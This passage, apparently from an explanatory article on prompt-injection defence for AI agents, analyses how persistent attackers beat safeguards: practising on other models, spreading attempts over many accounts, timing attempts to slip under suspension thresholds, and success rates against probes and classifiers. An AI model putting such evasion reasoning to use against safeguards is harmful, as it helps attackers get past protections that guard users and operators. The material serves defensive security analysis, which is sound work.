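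Attackers can also practise on other models. Gray Swan selects attacks for its collections because they work on several models. For Anthropic's coding tests, it trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. An attacker who prepares this way may need only a few attempts on the target, and a limit on those attempts wouldn't cover the practice.

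### Account suspension

Suspension differs from a fixed limit because the attacker doesn't know which attempt will be the last. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the system detects each unsuccessful attempt with probability d and immediately suspends the account. An attempt then ends the attack with a success with probability p, or with a suspension with probability d(1 − p). Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that the attack ends in success is

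p / (p + d(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of succeeding (p) and a 10% chance of being detected (d), the attacker has about a 1.0% chance of succeeding before being suspended. If d is only 1%, that chance rises to 9.1%. Without suspension, an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed. As a rule of thumb, keeping the attacker's chance of success below 1% requires d to be about 100 times p.

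Extra accounts make suspension less effective too. If each account gives the attacker a 1.0% chance of success, 70 accounts give about a 50% chance. Suspension works best when the operator can link accounts to the same person.

Mistaken suspensions limit how strict the system can be. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and suspends an account after a single flag. Someone who sends 25 messages a week, the average for ChatGPT users in mid-2025, would then have a 2.5% chance each week of losing their account. Requiring three flags in the same week lowers this to about two in a million, if the errors are independent. But it also raises the chance of success for an attacker who makes all their attempts within a week, from 1.0% to about 2.9% per account. The errors won't be independent for a nurse or a security researcher whose normal work resembles misuse.

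Anthropic considers 200 attempts per scenario a generous allowance for an attacker, partly because repeated attempts are more likely to be detected. This is reasonable for someone who repeatedly attacks one monitored account, but less convincing for attacks that are spread across many accounts or were developed elsewhere.

### Lowering the chance of success and limiting the damage

Safeguards that make each attempt less likely to succeed help against every kind of attacker, but they may only delay a persistent one. Anthropic's prompt injection probes check the material an agent receives and flag anything that looks like a hidden instruction. Against the stronger version of Shade, they reduced the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. The attacker still broke all 40 scenarios when given 200 attempts at each.

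The same problem appeared in an earlier test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in computer use with extended reasoning. Safeguards lowered the attack success rate for a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but over 200 attempts the rate was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them. That difference is one scenario out of 14, so it is probably chance, but the test gives no evidence that the safeguards helped against 200 attempts.

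Combining safeguards did better in Anthropic's browser tests. Auto mode pairs the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With it on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. If those scenarios were a random sample, the chance of at least one success in ten such attempts would be at most 2.7%, at 95% confidence. For 100 independent attempts of the same kind, that limit would rise to 24%. The attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so these limits don't apply to an attacker who adapts to auto mode.

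In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) says he thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but sees much progress in blocking it in specific cases. If he is right, defenders should assume that a persistent enough attacker will get through, and should limit what that attacker can gain. VentureBeat recommends restricting what an agent can access and requiring a person to approve high-risk actions. An agent without access to a customer database can't leak it, however many times an attacker tries. Human approval protects less, because each request is another chance for a person to make a mistake.
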